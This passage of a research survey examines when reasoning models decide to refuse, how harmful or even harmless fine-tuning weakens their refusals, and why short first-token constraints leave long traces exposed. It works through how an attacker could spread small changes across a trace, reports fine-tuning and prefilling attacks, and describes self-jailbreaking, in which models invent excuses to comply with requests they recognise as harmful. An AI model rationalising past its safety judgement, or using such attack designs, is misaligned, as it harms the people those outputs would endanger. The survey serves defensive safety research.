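Many traces look like deliberation. The model raises a concern about the request, considers an innocent explanation, then returns to the concern. To find out whether such passages have any effect, Ri and colleagues collected four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Three large commercial models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral, and each sentence was given the majority label. All three models agreed on 64% of sentences, so the labels are only moderately reliable.

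Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched at least once from one leaning to the other. The researchers cut each of these traces just before and just after the switch and generated 100 answers from each cut. In 71% to 92% of switches, the share of refusals didn't change by a statistically significant amount. About three-quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome. For example, the trace might contain doubts about the request while nearly all the answers generated from it complied.

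This is the study's strongest evidence that reasoning traces affect the decision less than they seem to. It compares answers before and after the same passage, which avoids the main weakness of continuation variance, but here too the model had to stop and answer wherever the trace was cut. It would also miss a slow drift in which no single switch has a large effect.

The remaining switches did change the answers, 87% to 98% of them in the direction the text suggested. GPT-OSS averaged 0.09 of these effective switches per trace and Olmo 0.19, so they are uncommon but not negligible. They show that text in the middle of a trace can change whether the model refuses. This rarely happens when the model is left alone, but that matters little to someone who wants to exploit it by choosing the training data.

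### A refusal score that drops at the end

Yin and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers and applied it at every token of the prompt and trace. They call the probe's probability of refusal the "refusal score". In models that often comply with harmful requests, including the distilled DeepSeek models, the score rose gradually, levelled off high and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens of the trace, which are the fixed tokens of the end-of-thinking marker. In safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and the reasoning version of Qwen3, the score dropped little or not at all, and in some it rose at the end.

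The researchers concluded that the less safe models detect harmful requests and are on course to refuse them throughout the trace, until something suppresses the refusal just before the answer. They looked for the cause among the attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, they calculated how much its output alone would raise or lower the refusal score at the end of the trace. A few heads, mostly in later layers, lowered it strongly.

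Switching off 3% of the heads reduced attack success to below 10%. For comparison, two of the unmodified DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to about 31% and 32% of a set of direct harmful requests. Switching off 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score.

This is good evidence that those heads contribute to compliance, because changing them changed what the models did. It is weaker evidence about timing. The experiment's formula reduces a head's output at every token, so the improvement could have come from earlier in the trace. Yin and colleagues also report no test of over-refusal for the modified models, which may have refused more requests of every kind.

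The high score during the trace is harder to interpret because of the probe's training data. The examples of refusal were harmful requests that the model had refused, and the examples of ordinary answers were harmless requests that it had answered. The two groups therefore differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model is about to refuse. The training data included no harmful requests that the model was about to fulfil, which is the case the study is about.

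All of the training activations also came from the last token before the answer, where a probe could well detect a coming refusal. In the middle of a trace about explosives, the model isn't about to answer, and a high score may mean only that the text is about something harmful. If so, the models recognised harm throughout the trace, but the score didn't reflect what they would do until the end. The earlier high scores then wouldn't show an intention to refuse that later disappeared.

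Other evidence makes this interpretation plausible. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined how medical language models respond to unsafe clinical requests. Signs of safety concern appeared while a model processed the request, including in six cases where it then complied. Signs of refusal appeared only while it was generating text, and they never appeared in those six cases.

Yamaguchi and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about using one probe at different positions. They calculated one refusal direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the tokens of the trace, and the two were not very similar. On 24 prompts that the Llama-based DeepSeek model normally refused, removing the trace direction raised its mean compliance score to 0.89, while removing the end-of-prompt direction raised it only to 0.29. In the other three models, removing the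 end-of-prompt direction had the somewhat larger effect.

Three groups tracked that DeepSeek model's activations and obtained three different curves, which also shows how much the choice of measure matters. Yin and colleagues found a high score that drops at the end of the trace. Yang, Yu and colleagues compared the model with an ordinary chat model from the same family, using a refusal measure derived from the chat model, and found a sharp drop at the first generated token. Some of that drop was unrelated to harm, since it also occurred with harmless prompts.

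Ri and colleagues measured how far apart the activations for refusals and compliances are at each position $t$, relative to how much they vary within each group:

$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert\mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W(t)}.$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average activations for outputs that end in refusal and in compliance, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W$ is the total variance within the groups. $J$ was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. Traces on different subjects have diverged by the middle, which increases the variance and lowers $J$, so the drop doesn't mean that the activations no longer encode the outcome.

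What a model writes after its trace is cut short is more direct evidence of when it decides than these curves, which can't settle the question. When Yin and colleagues cut the trace short and made the DeepSeek models answer at once, the drop in the score was smaller and the models refused more often. So further reasoning makes these models more likely to comply.

### Why the three studies seem to disagree

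The choice of prompts explains much of the conflict between findings of gradual and early decisions. Both studies include GPT-OSS, but Yamaguchi and colleagues traced its decisions only on the small minority of prompts where the outcome varied, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all prompts, most of which probably had a predictable outcome. Both results can be true of the same model, because it nearly always refuses some requests, nearly always answers others, and decides the hard cases as it reasons.

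If a model refuses a request every time its whole output is resampled, the refusal decision comes before the first token of the trace. Resampling leaves the model's weights unchanged, so this shows only that the unmodified model reliably refuses. Even with a defence that protects the beginning of the trace, the model might stop refusing if fine-tuning changed how it reasons in the middle.

Two findings suggest that it might not. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that even for requests a distilled DeepSeek model normally refuses, the refusal depends partly on the text of the trace as well as on the activations. In Zhu and colleagues' recovery tests, a DeepSeek model without recovery training usually did not sustain a refusing start once the trace had turned towards compliance.

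Training can also change how much the first token reveals. Ri and colleagues repeated their probe on models with additional safety training. Where that training used traces written by other models, the AUROC at the first token fell by 0.11 on average. A defender who measures where in its trace a model decides therefore can't assume the result will still apply after fine-tuning.

The premise that reasoning models decide late is thus only partly right. The prompt alone often makes one outcome very likely. When it doesn't, the first sentence of the trace can settle the outcome in a distilled model, while GPT-OSS may need much of the trace. But in all of these cases, the first token or two of the trace look much the same whether the model will refuse or comply. This is a larger problem than late decisions for a defence that works by preserving those tokens.

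### How long the traces are

Two of the studies give the decision's position as a share of the trace, so an early decision can still come well past the fifth token. Published trace lengths for harmful prompts vary widely. In the *ReasoningShield* (2025) test set, unsafe traces range from almost nothing to more than 3,000 tokens, and a substantial share exceed 500. In one of the paper's comparison sets of ordinary answers, almost every answer is shorter than 250 tokens. Ri and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per trace, and fewer than 1% of traces reached that limit.

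The length of a reasoning trace depends on how clear the case is. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that a model trained to adapt its reasoning to the request wrote its shortest traces for hate speech and its longest for ambiguous categories such as unqualified advice. A question about removing a car's driver-assistance system led to a 593-token trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues print a much shorter one, in which GPT-OSS refuses to help poison neighbourhood pets after four sentences totalling 30 words.

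| Length of trace | First 20% | Share of the trace in a five-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 10 tokens | 10% |
| 500 tokens | 100 tokens | 1% |
| 3,000 tokens | 600 tokens | 0.17% |

A five-token window covers the first fifth of a trace only if the trace has 25 tokens or fewer. In a 3,000-token trace, the first fifth is 600 tokens, so the finding that answers mostly agree after 20% is compatible with a decision at token 6 or token 600. Ri and colleagues made no cuts between those points, so their data don't show how many tokens a constraint on the trace opening would need to cover. Five tokens cover a larger share of a short trace, but short traces tend to come from the clear-cut requests that models already refuse most reliably.

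Length may also weaken a refusal directly. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the refusal signal in a model's activations weakens as more unrelated reasoning precedes the answer. *RAPO* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model's traces contained a larger share of safety reasoning when it refused than when an attack succeeded. This correlation may not be causal, since a model that is going to refuse has more reason to write about safety. But if the share does affect refusal, a few safe sentences at the start would have less effect the longer the model then reasons about how to do the task.

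## Why a long trace gives an attacker more positions to shift

A five-token window leaves almost all of a long trace unprotected. This matters little for a chat model's ordinary refusals, because almost nothing outside the window can change the outcome. No published experiment appears to have measured how the changes from harmful fine-tuning are distributed across a reasoning trace, so the case for treating length as a weakness rests on arithmetic and on findings from other kinds of training.

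### The smallest change that produces compliance

Suppose, for illustration, that a reasoning model complies with 2% of harmful requests and an attacker wants it to comply with 90%. KL divergence puts a lower limit on how much the model has to change. Over whole responses, the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference model is a sum over tokens:

$$D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{t}\mathbb E_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

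The average is over text that the fine-tuned model writes. The formula holds because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses the formula to estimate the divergence with less random error.

The same reasoning works if the outcome comes first and the wording second. Let $p$ be the fine-tuned model's probability of complying and $q$ the reference model's. Then

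$$D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}+p\,D_{\text{comply}}+(1-p)\,D_{\text{refuse}},$$

where the last two divergences measure how differently the two models word their complying and refusing responses. Neither can be negative, so the total is at least

$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.02}+0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.98}\approx3.2\text{ nats}.$$

Spread evenly, 3.2 nats of divergence is 0.64 nats per token over five tokens, but only about 0.001 over 3,000. A limit on each token's divergence therefore constrains a long response much less. Suppose a model complies 2% of the time and a defence holds every token to 0.01 nats. If only five tokens can change, compliance cannot rise above about 8%. Complete compliance requires $\ln 50\approx3.9$ nats, so the limit no longer rules it out once about 400 tokens can change.

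The 3.2 nats are the minimum total change required, and they don't prove that an attacker can spread it so thinly. To achieve this minimum, the fine-tuned model would have to write the reference model's complying responses, with the same wording, 45 times as often. Let $h_t$ be the probability of compliance given the first $t$ tokens. The minimum change alters the distribution at a position only if the choice of token there affects $h_t$. If the first token settles the outcome, all 3.2 nats fall on that token, however long the response is. If the outcome depends on many small choices along the trace, as it seems to for GPT-OSS on hard cases, the 3.2 nats are spread over all of them.

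Real fine-tuning concentrates its changes at a small share of token positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter model with versions of it that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics. The next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions after one training recipe and more than 98% after another. Putting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's solutions recovered the gain in accuracy, and the reverse swap removed it. On average, the distributions differed most near the start of a solution, but individual solutions had peaks throughout.

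An attack as concentrated as the sparser recipe would still have about 60 positions to use in a 3,000-token trace, at an average of 0.05 nats each. Supervised fine-tuning, which most published attacks use, changed many more positions and raised the divergence across the whole response. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning shifted tokens of many kinds. A trace about a harmful request could also change course at "But" or "So".

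### How long the opening keeps its influence

A constraint on the trace opening helps only while the opening still affects the outcome. A simple model treats the trace as being in one of two states after each sentence, heading for refusal or heading for compliance. With each new sentence, a trace heading for refusal switches to compliance with probability $a$, and a trace heading for compliance switches to refusal with probability $b$. If $r_n$ is the probability of heading for refusal $n$ sentences after the opening, then

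$$r_{n+1}=(1-a)\,r_n+b\,(1-r_n)=b+(1-a-b)\,r_n.$$

Now compare a trace that opens towards refusal ($r_0=1$) with one that opens towards compliance ($r_0=0$). Each sentence multiplies the difference between their values of $r_n$ by $1-a-b$, so after $n$ sentences the opening's remaining influence is

$$(1-a-b)^n.$$

With the illustrative values $a=b=0.01$ and $n=100$, the influence of the opening is 0.13. The trace is heading for refusal 57% of the time after a refusing opening and 43% after a complying one. If $a+b$ is only 0.001, the influence after 100 sentences is still 0.90.

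Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply a model of this kind, called a Markov chain, to ordinary language models in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*. In their worked example, the chance of leaving refusal is 0.3 per step and the chance of returning is 0.2, so the opening's influence halves at every step. They argue that repeated training in favour of refusal can make the chance of leaving it almost zero, and they treat refusal as permanent once the model has produced it. This assumption suits a chat model, which usually stops soon after refusing. A reasoning model keeps writing after a sentence that favours refusal, so it has many more chances to switch.

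To estimate $a$ and $b$, a researcher could resample the rest of the output from the end of each sentence, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, and label the sentence "refusing" if most of the resulting answers refuse and "complying" otherwise. The share of refusing sentences followed by a complying one estimates $a$, and the share of complying sentences followed by a refusing one estimates $b$. Each sentence would need many samples, because chance alone would produce apparent switches wherever the refusal rate is near one half. Labelling sentences by what they appear to argue would take less computation, but Ri and colleagues found that most such changes of direction don't affect the outcome.

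Counting switches between states is routine. *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimated switching rates between five risk levels from 2,375 steps in 285 runs of AI agents, and found that an agent in the safe state stayed there at the next step 54% of the time. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) did the same for clusters of reasoning steps. No comparable count appears to exist for refusal in reasoning traces. Ri and colleagues' study allows a rough estimate, since it found 0.09 switches per trace that changed the outcome for GPT-OSS and 0.19 for Olmo. If those traces averaged 100 sentences and switches were equally likely in both directions, the opening's influence at the end would be between 0.68 and 0.84. The influence of a refusing opening may therefore last quite well in a model that nobody has attacked, although this estimate leaves out slow drifts and treats all requests alike.

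An attacker could fine-tune a model on traces that begin as the reference model would and turn towards compliance some sentences later. Suppose that the chance per sentence of switching from refusal to compliance, $a$, and the chance of switching back, $b$, are both 0.0005 before the attack, and that training raises $a$ to 0.02. After 100 sentences, the share of refusing openings that still lead to refusal falls from 95% to 15%. Under these assumptions, the fine-tuned model diverges from the reference model by about 2.4 nats over the whole trace, or 0.0012 per token if a sentence has 20 tokens.

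Constrained fine-tuning would hardly slow this down. A 40-fold rise in $a$ adds 3.7 nats to the log-probability of switching. Even if the whole increase falls on one token after the fifth, where $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight on further training on that token is still $2\sigma(-0.37)\approx0.82$.

An attacker might also lower $b$. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, sorted segments of reasoning traces into questions about the request, safe statements, harmful statements and neutral ones. These questions, such as whether the request breaks a safety policy, were common in safe responses and almost absent from unsafe ones, and were the segments most likely to lead directly to a safe statement. Training a model on traces without such questions could plausibly make returns to safe statements rarer.

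### A five-token penalty in a 3,000-token loss

Length can also weaken a constraint at the positions it does cover. Training code often averages the loss over tokens. Suppose that a defence adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the divergence $D_t$ at the first five tokens of a response with $T$ tokens. If $\ell_t$ is the ordinary loss at position $t$, the average is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1T\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{5}D_t\right].$$

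The penalty's coefficient is $\lambda/T$, so it is 30 times smaller for a 3,000-token response than for a 100-token one. The ordinary loss on each token shrinks by the same factor, so the balance between the two at the five protected positions doesn't change. But every position uses the same weights, so training on the other tokens also changes the model's predictions for the first five. The longer response has 2,995 other tokens instead of 95. Relative to the penalty, their combined gradient could be about 30 times as large if they all push the weights in the same direction, or between five and six times as large if their directions are unrelated.

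A defender can average the penalty separately, over only the positions it applies to, so that its strength doesn't depend on the length of the customer's responses. The anchoring loss that Tian and colleagues used for chat models works this way. Summing the whole loss instead of averaging it doesn't restore the balance, because it enlarges every term equally.

Constrained fine-tuning has a related problem that rescaling can't fix. Its weight $w_t$ is always between 0 and 2, so the gradient at a protected position can vary in strength but always pushes the probability of the training token up. If training on later tokens makes a harmful opening more likely, the constraint stops adding to the increase but doesn't reverse it.

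### Whether late tokens are hard to move

All of this assumes that training can shift late tokens. Analyses of safety training find that late positions receive little training signal, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. An attacker who trains the same model might face the same difficulty.

Lyu and colleagues, who argue that a model learns little from tokens it already expects, prove a bound on the effect. If the model gives each late token of the training text a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient from that token is at most

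$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the model's scores. They also prove that late gradients stay small over a fixed number of updates if the learning rate is low enough, so the model's late predictions remain close to where they started.

The bound applies to each token, however, so the bound on the total grows with the number of late tokens. Suppose, as before, that the size of a token's gradient is 1 minus its probability, and that all 2,995 late tokens have a probability of 0.99. If their gradients all point the same way, they add up to about 30, while the first five tokens can contribute at most 5. If the directions are unrelated, the late total is about 0.5 and the maximum for the first five is about 2.2. So even when the late tokens are nearly certain, which is the case the theorem covers, they might outweigh the first five. At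 the probability of about 0.5 that Lyu and colleagues measured, they would do so in both cases.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2026) repeats the argument that early tokens affect many terms of the loss, and adds a second mechanism. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which the researchers say dilutes their gradients as these pass through the model's attention layers. Their evidence is that the KL divergence between a safety-trained Llama model and its base model falls from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. This shows where safety training changed the model, but not that diluted gradients caused the pattern. Twenty tokens is also only about one sentence of a trace.

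A third analysis, by Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, concerns training in which the model writes its own responses and receives a score for harm. If $h_t$ now stands for the expected harm given the first $t$ tokens, the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of expected harm is

$$G_t=\mathbb E_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

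A position contributes only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm. Once the text so far determines how harmful the response will be, every later position contributes zero. Young also proves that the squared size of $G_t$ is at most a constant times the variance in harm that position $t$ accounts for, and that these variances add up to the total variance in harm.

Young's result doesn't protect late positions against supervised attacks, where every token of the attacker's text has its own loss whether or not it affects harm. It does apply to an attacker who uses reinforcement fine-tuning to reward harmful answers. If the model complies with 2% of requests, that attacker would get little training signal at first, since the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is then $0.02\times0.98\approx0.02$, compared with 0.25 for an even split. But the signal falls wherever the outcome is still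 undecided. If a model decides in the middle of the trace, the attacker's training would act there, far from a constraint on the first tokens.

Lyu and colleagues' bound depends on the model assigning high probability to the training text, but an attacker can choose text with low probability. If a training trace contains reasons to refuse and then switches to helping, the reference model might give the token where it switches a probability of 0.0005. At that probability, the gradient is 99.95% of its maximum, whether the switch comes at token 6 or token 600. The tokens after the switch may well have small gradients, but this doesn't hinder the attacker, because the model can already continue in that direction without further training.

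Experiments by Lyu and colleagues support this reading. They cut refusals off at random points, inserted the start of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Inserting just ten tokens often stopped Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma model from refusing. They then trained copies of the Llama model on the 256 safety examples from Qi and colleagues' recovery training in three ways: on plain refusals, on refusals after a harmful start, and on refusals after harmful text inserted at random points. For the last, they tried 32 insertion points per example and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. The table gives the percentage of these insertion attacks that succeeded.

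| Harmful tokens inserted | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain refusals | 76.6 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Trained on harmful starts | 18.4 | 22.3 | 27.6 | 34.3 |
| Trained on inserted harm | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

A small dataset thus changed how the model continues a response that is already well under way and contains text it would otherwise have continued harmfully. Bach and colleagues report a similar result for their own remedy in the preprint *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, where training that targeted tokens the base model still preferred lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 90.1% to 14.8%.

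Safety training seems to leave late positions unprotected because its data rarely trains the model to change its behavior there, rather than because those positions are hard to change. An attacker's data can change them, as it did in the chat-model tests where constrained fine-tuning failed to prevent harm later in the response. Extending this to reasoning models is still an inference, because a refusal is far shorter than most traces. Lyu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if no refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, without judging whether the text was harmful.

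### What the extra positions offer a defender

A trace that has turned towards compliance can turn back, so a longer trace also gives a defender more positions to shift. In the two-state model, the long-run share of traces heading for refusal is $b/(a+b)$. If an attack raises $a$ to 0.02 and $b$ is 0.0005, that share is about 2%. If the defender raises $b$ to 0.1 and it stays there under the attack, the share is 83%, and the opening no longer has much effect on the outcome.

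Small changes add up for the defender as they do for the attacker. Suppose a model writing harmful text has a one in 10,000 chance at each token of breaking off to refuse. Over 1,000 tokens, it has a 10% chance of refusing at least once. Raising the per-token chance to one in 1,000 shifts the model's distribution by about 0.0014 nats per token and increases the chance of at least one refusal to 63%.

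Young proposes a training objective with this effect. It penalises the model, at every position after harmful text, for a low probability of words that begin a refusal. If $p_0$ is the base model's probability of such a word at position $t$, the best response to the penalty once the harm is already settled is

$$p_t=\sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\mu\gamma^{t-1}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, determines how fast the penalty fades with position. A $\gamma$ of 0.99 reduces the penalty to less than 1% of its initial strength by token 500. Protecting a long trace would therefore require a $\gamma$ very close to 1, but the total divergence from the base model would then keep growing with the number of positions, which might weaken the model's other abilities. Young gives no experiments, and notes that stopping partway through can sometimes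 be worse than finishing with proper context.

A provider can also intervene while the model is running. Kim and colleagues built SafeRemind, which inserts into the trace a short reminder to reconsider safety. It adds the reminder at the end of a line if the model is unusually certain of its next token, which they interpret as a sign that the model has committed to a direction. On HarmBench, a safety classifier rated 45.0% of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses safe without the reminders and 90.5% with them. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 57.5% and 95.0%. The method doesn't alter the weights, so a customer's fine-tuning can't remove the reminders, though it could train the model to ignore them.

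An attacker can also make the trace turn towards compliance late, so that few sentences remain in which it could turn back. With $b=0.1$, a trace that turns ten sentences before its end has a 65% chance of turning back at least once, compared with 19% for a trace that turns two sentences before its end.

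## What fine-tuning has done to the safety of reasoning models

Several groups have measured a loss of safety after two kinds of training, both of which count as harmful fine-tuning. Some trained an existing reasoning model further, usually on harmful answers. Others taught a chat model to reason about mathematics, science or code, and its refusals weakened even though the training data contained nothing harmful.

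### Further training of existing reasoning models

Within weeks of R1's release, Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (*The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*, 2025) fine-tuned the Llama-based DeepSeek model on 240 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, showing it each example once. The attack success rate on 100 new requests rose from 2% to 96%. The same training raised the rate from 8% to 78% for Mistral-7B, a chat model.

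The dataset contained no reasoning traces, but the fine-tuned model still reasoned before answering. It rarely raised safety concerns in its traces, and when it did, it overrode them in later steps. Before the attack, it had sometimes started on the harmful task and then refused. Training on answers thus seems to have changed the model's reasoning far beyond the start of the trace, although Xu and colleagues judged this by reading outputs and give no counts.

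Their experiment can't show whether reasoning makes a model easier to attack, because the two models come from different families and had different safety training. They attribute much of Mistral's lower rate to answers that missed the point of the request, which reflects its ability more than its safety. Attacking a single model with reasoning switched on and off would be a fairer comparison. They also didn't compare token probabilities before and after the attack, so the experiment doesn't show which positions changed most.

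*TamperBench* (2026) reports similar attacks on Qwen3 models, using 64 harmful examples and a search for the most effective training settings. Qwen3-8B reached 0.81 and Qwen3-32B 0.86 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 and 0.93 for the 8B and 70B Llama-3 chat models. These results don't suggest that the Qwen3 models are unusually easy or hard to attack. But Qwen3 can answer with or without a trace, and a single score per model doesn't separate the two modes.

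Even training meant to improve safety can reduce it. As a baseline for their own method, Yang, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on SafeChain, a dataset designed to make reasoning models safer. Attack success on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, rose from 5.8% to 38.3%. The same training slightly lowered attack success for the Llama-based DeepSeek model, which started at 37.3%, plausibly because SafeChain's examples are more cautious than that model but less cautious than Qwen3. Training Qwen3-8B on STAR-1 instead cut attack success to zero but raised over-refusal from 1.6% to 44.8%.

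Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, found that altered traces in training data can change a model's behavior on tasks the data doesn't cover. They also cite earlier research in which vulnerabilities a model acquired with reasoning off persisted with reasoning on.

### Harmless training and self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. On StrongReject, attack success rates were below 5% for the corresponding models without this training and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models.

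In many of the failures, the model wrote in its trace that the request was harmful, then made up its own excuse for helping. It might assume that someone asking how to steal credit card data was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Other excuses were that the question was hypothetical, educational or for a story, that helping might do some good, or that the law might allow an exception. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the excuses resemble those that people use to get around a model's safety training.

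Self-jailbreaking occurred in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so it explains only part of the loss of safety. The researchers used GPT-5 to label the sentences of each trace, and also labelled 250 traces by hand to check its accuracy. About 94% of the traces GPT-5 flagged contained self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93% of the traces that contained it.

The excuses don't seem to come directly from the training data. One of the models, s1.1-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 science problems and puzzles with worked traces. Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in those examples.

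Yong and Bach's attack success rates are probably high partly because of how they scored answers. They counted any answer that scored above 1 on a scale of 1 to 5 as a success, and a 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. They also fixed the length of the trace at 500 tokens, which could have cut off later corrections. Results for the Llama-based DeepSeek model show how much such choices matter. Before any further training, its attack success rate was 2% in Xu and colleagues' test, 37% in Yang, Yu and colleagues' test, and at least 60% in Yong and Bach's. The last two tests used the same requests.

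The evidence that the models still recognised harm is better. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its trace. When asked directly, the models also classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. This test is weak, however, because every request was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

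### What an excuse does to the activations

Yong and Bach then examined how the excuses affect s1.1-7B's activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. To find the compliance direction, they used system prompts to instruct the original Qwen model either to help with everything or to refuse everything, and compared its average activations in the two cases. They found the perceived-harm direction the same way, instructing the model to label every request harmful or every request harmless.

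Researchers analysed 102 hand-labelled cases of self-jailbreaking. Whenever the model wrote an excuse, they had the model rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as an excuse, keeping all the earlier text the same. The original excuses moved the activations 3.1 units towards compliance on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9 units. The rewritten sentences had almost no effect, with changes of −0.2 and +0.1.

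Because the earlier text was identical, the excuse must have caused the difference in activations. The experiment doesn't show how often an excuse changed the final answer, since Yong and Bach report no refusal rates for the rewritten traces. Resampling the answers after each version of the trace would measure this.

They tested whether the model could still refuse after an excuse. Without intervention, about 90% of its answers at least outlined how to carry out the request. Adding the perceived-harm direction to the activations after the excuse produced more refusals, and stronger additions had a larger effect, so the model could still refuse at that point. But a strong enough addition might cause a refusal after any text, so this result doesn't prove that the model complied because it perceived less harm.

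### Why a first-token constraint could miss it

In one published trace, s1.1-7B responds to a request for help creating a website that promotes white supremacy. It begins "Alright, so I need to figure out how to create" such a site, and starts listing what it would need to know. In the sixth sentence, it writes that promoting hate is illegal in many places. Its first excuse, a mock website for educational purposes, comes only in the seventh sentence, after about 85 words. More excuses follow over the next 16 sentences.

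A five-token constraint on this trace would cover little more than "Alright, so I need", which the model could write whether or not it later made up an excuse.

Constraining the opening of the final answer wouldn't help much here either, because the answer already starts by calling such a website illegal and unethical, then offers a step-by-step guide, supposedly for education or satire. The reference model might also comply after reading the same excuses. Yong and Bach found that adding sentences from s1.1-7B's traces to harmful requests could get the original Qwen model to comply. They put the sentences in the request, so this doesn't directly show what the reference model would do after a whole trace.

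The opening is intact only in a limited sense, because fine-tuning had made s1.1-7B more inclined to comply before it wrote anything. At the last token of the prompt, its activations already point strongly towards compliance, while those of the original Qwen model point strongly away from it. The model also takes on the task in the first sentence of its trace, and in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, distilled DeepSeek models mostly complied after openings like that. A constraint on the whole first sentence might therefore have caught some of the change that a five-token window would miss.

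### Repair with 50 safety examples

Very little safety data restored most refusals. Yong and Bach added 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 reasoning examples and trained the Qwen model again from the start. They did the same with a Llama chat model. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. WildJailbreak is a collection of requests that use many tactics to get around safety training.

| Test | Qwen-based, reasoning data only | Qwen-based, with 50 safety examples | Llama-based, reasoning data only | Llama-based, with 50 safety examples |
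|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| StrongReject with prefilling | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The Qwen-based model's scores on science and mathematics tests did not fall. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples hardly improved the result for Llama, with 7.8% on StrongReject and 21.4% on WildJailbreak.

About 37% of the repaired Qwen model's safe outputs still contained an attempt at self-jailbreaking, in which the model wrote an excuse for complying but then refused. Its activations before the trace also pointed less towards compliance than the unrepaired model's did. An excuse therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself, and its effect seems to depend on how likely the model already was to comply.

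The safety examples may also have changed how the trace opens. The STAR-1 example printed by Yong and Bach and their sample trace from the repaired model both begin "Okay, so the user is asking". This opening treats the request as someone else's, as did the openings that usually led to refusals in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but an easy check would be to give the unrepaired model this opening and count its refusals.

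Yong and Bach included the safety data in the reasoning training. They did not test whether the repair lasts when someone later fine-tunes the model without such data.

### How much of the loss comes from fine-tuning

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of fine-tuning by testing two Qwen2.5 chat models before and after it. They trained the models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples, mostly mathematics and code, averaging about 2,400 tokens each. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 20.3% of 300 requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so for 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

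These increases are much smaller than Yong and Bach's, even though the larger model is the one s1.1-7B was made from. The training data, test requests and scoring all differ, so it's unclear how much of the gap is real. Still, training on harmless reasoning data made models less safe in both studies.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. The same training did not raise the rate of harmful answers in a small Mistral model, and it had mixed effects on the safety of a Gemma model. Two runs on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also did not show the pattern Zhu, Zhao and colleagues were looking for, in which safety falls while reasoning ability holds steady or improves. Yong and Bach did find self-jailbreaking in a 14-billion-parameter s1.1 model, so size alone probably doesn't explain the Qwen2.5 result.

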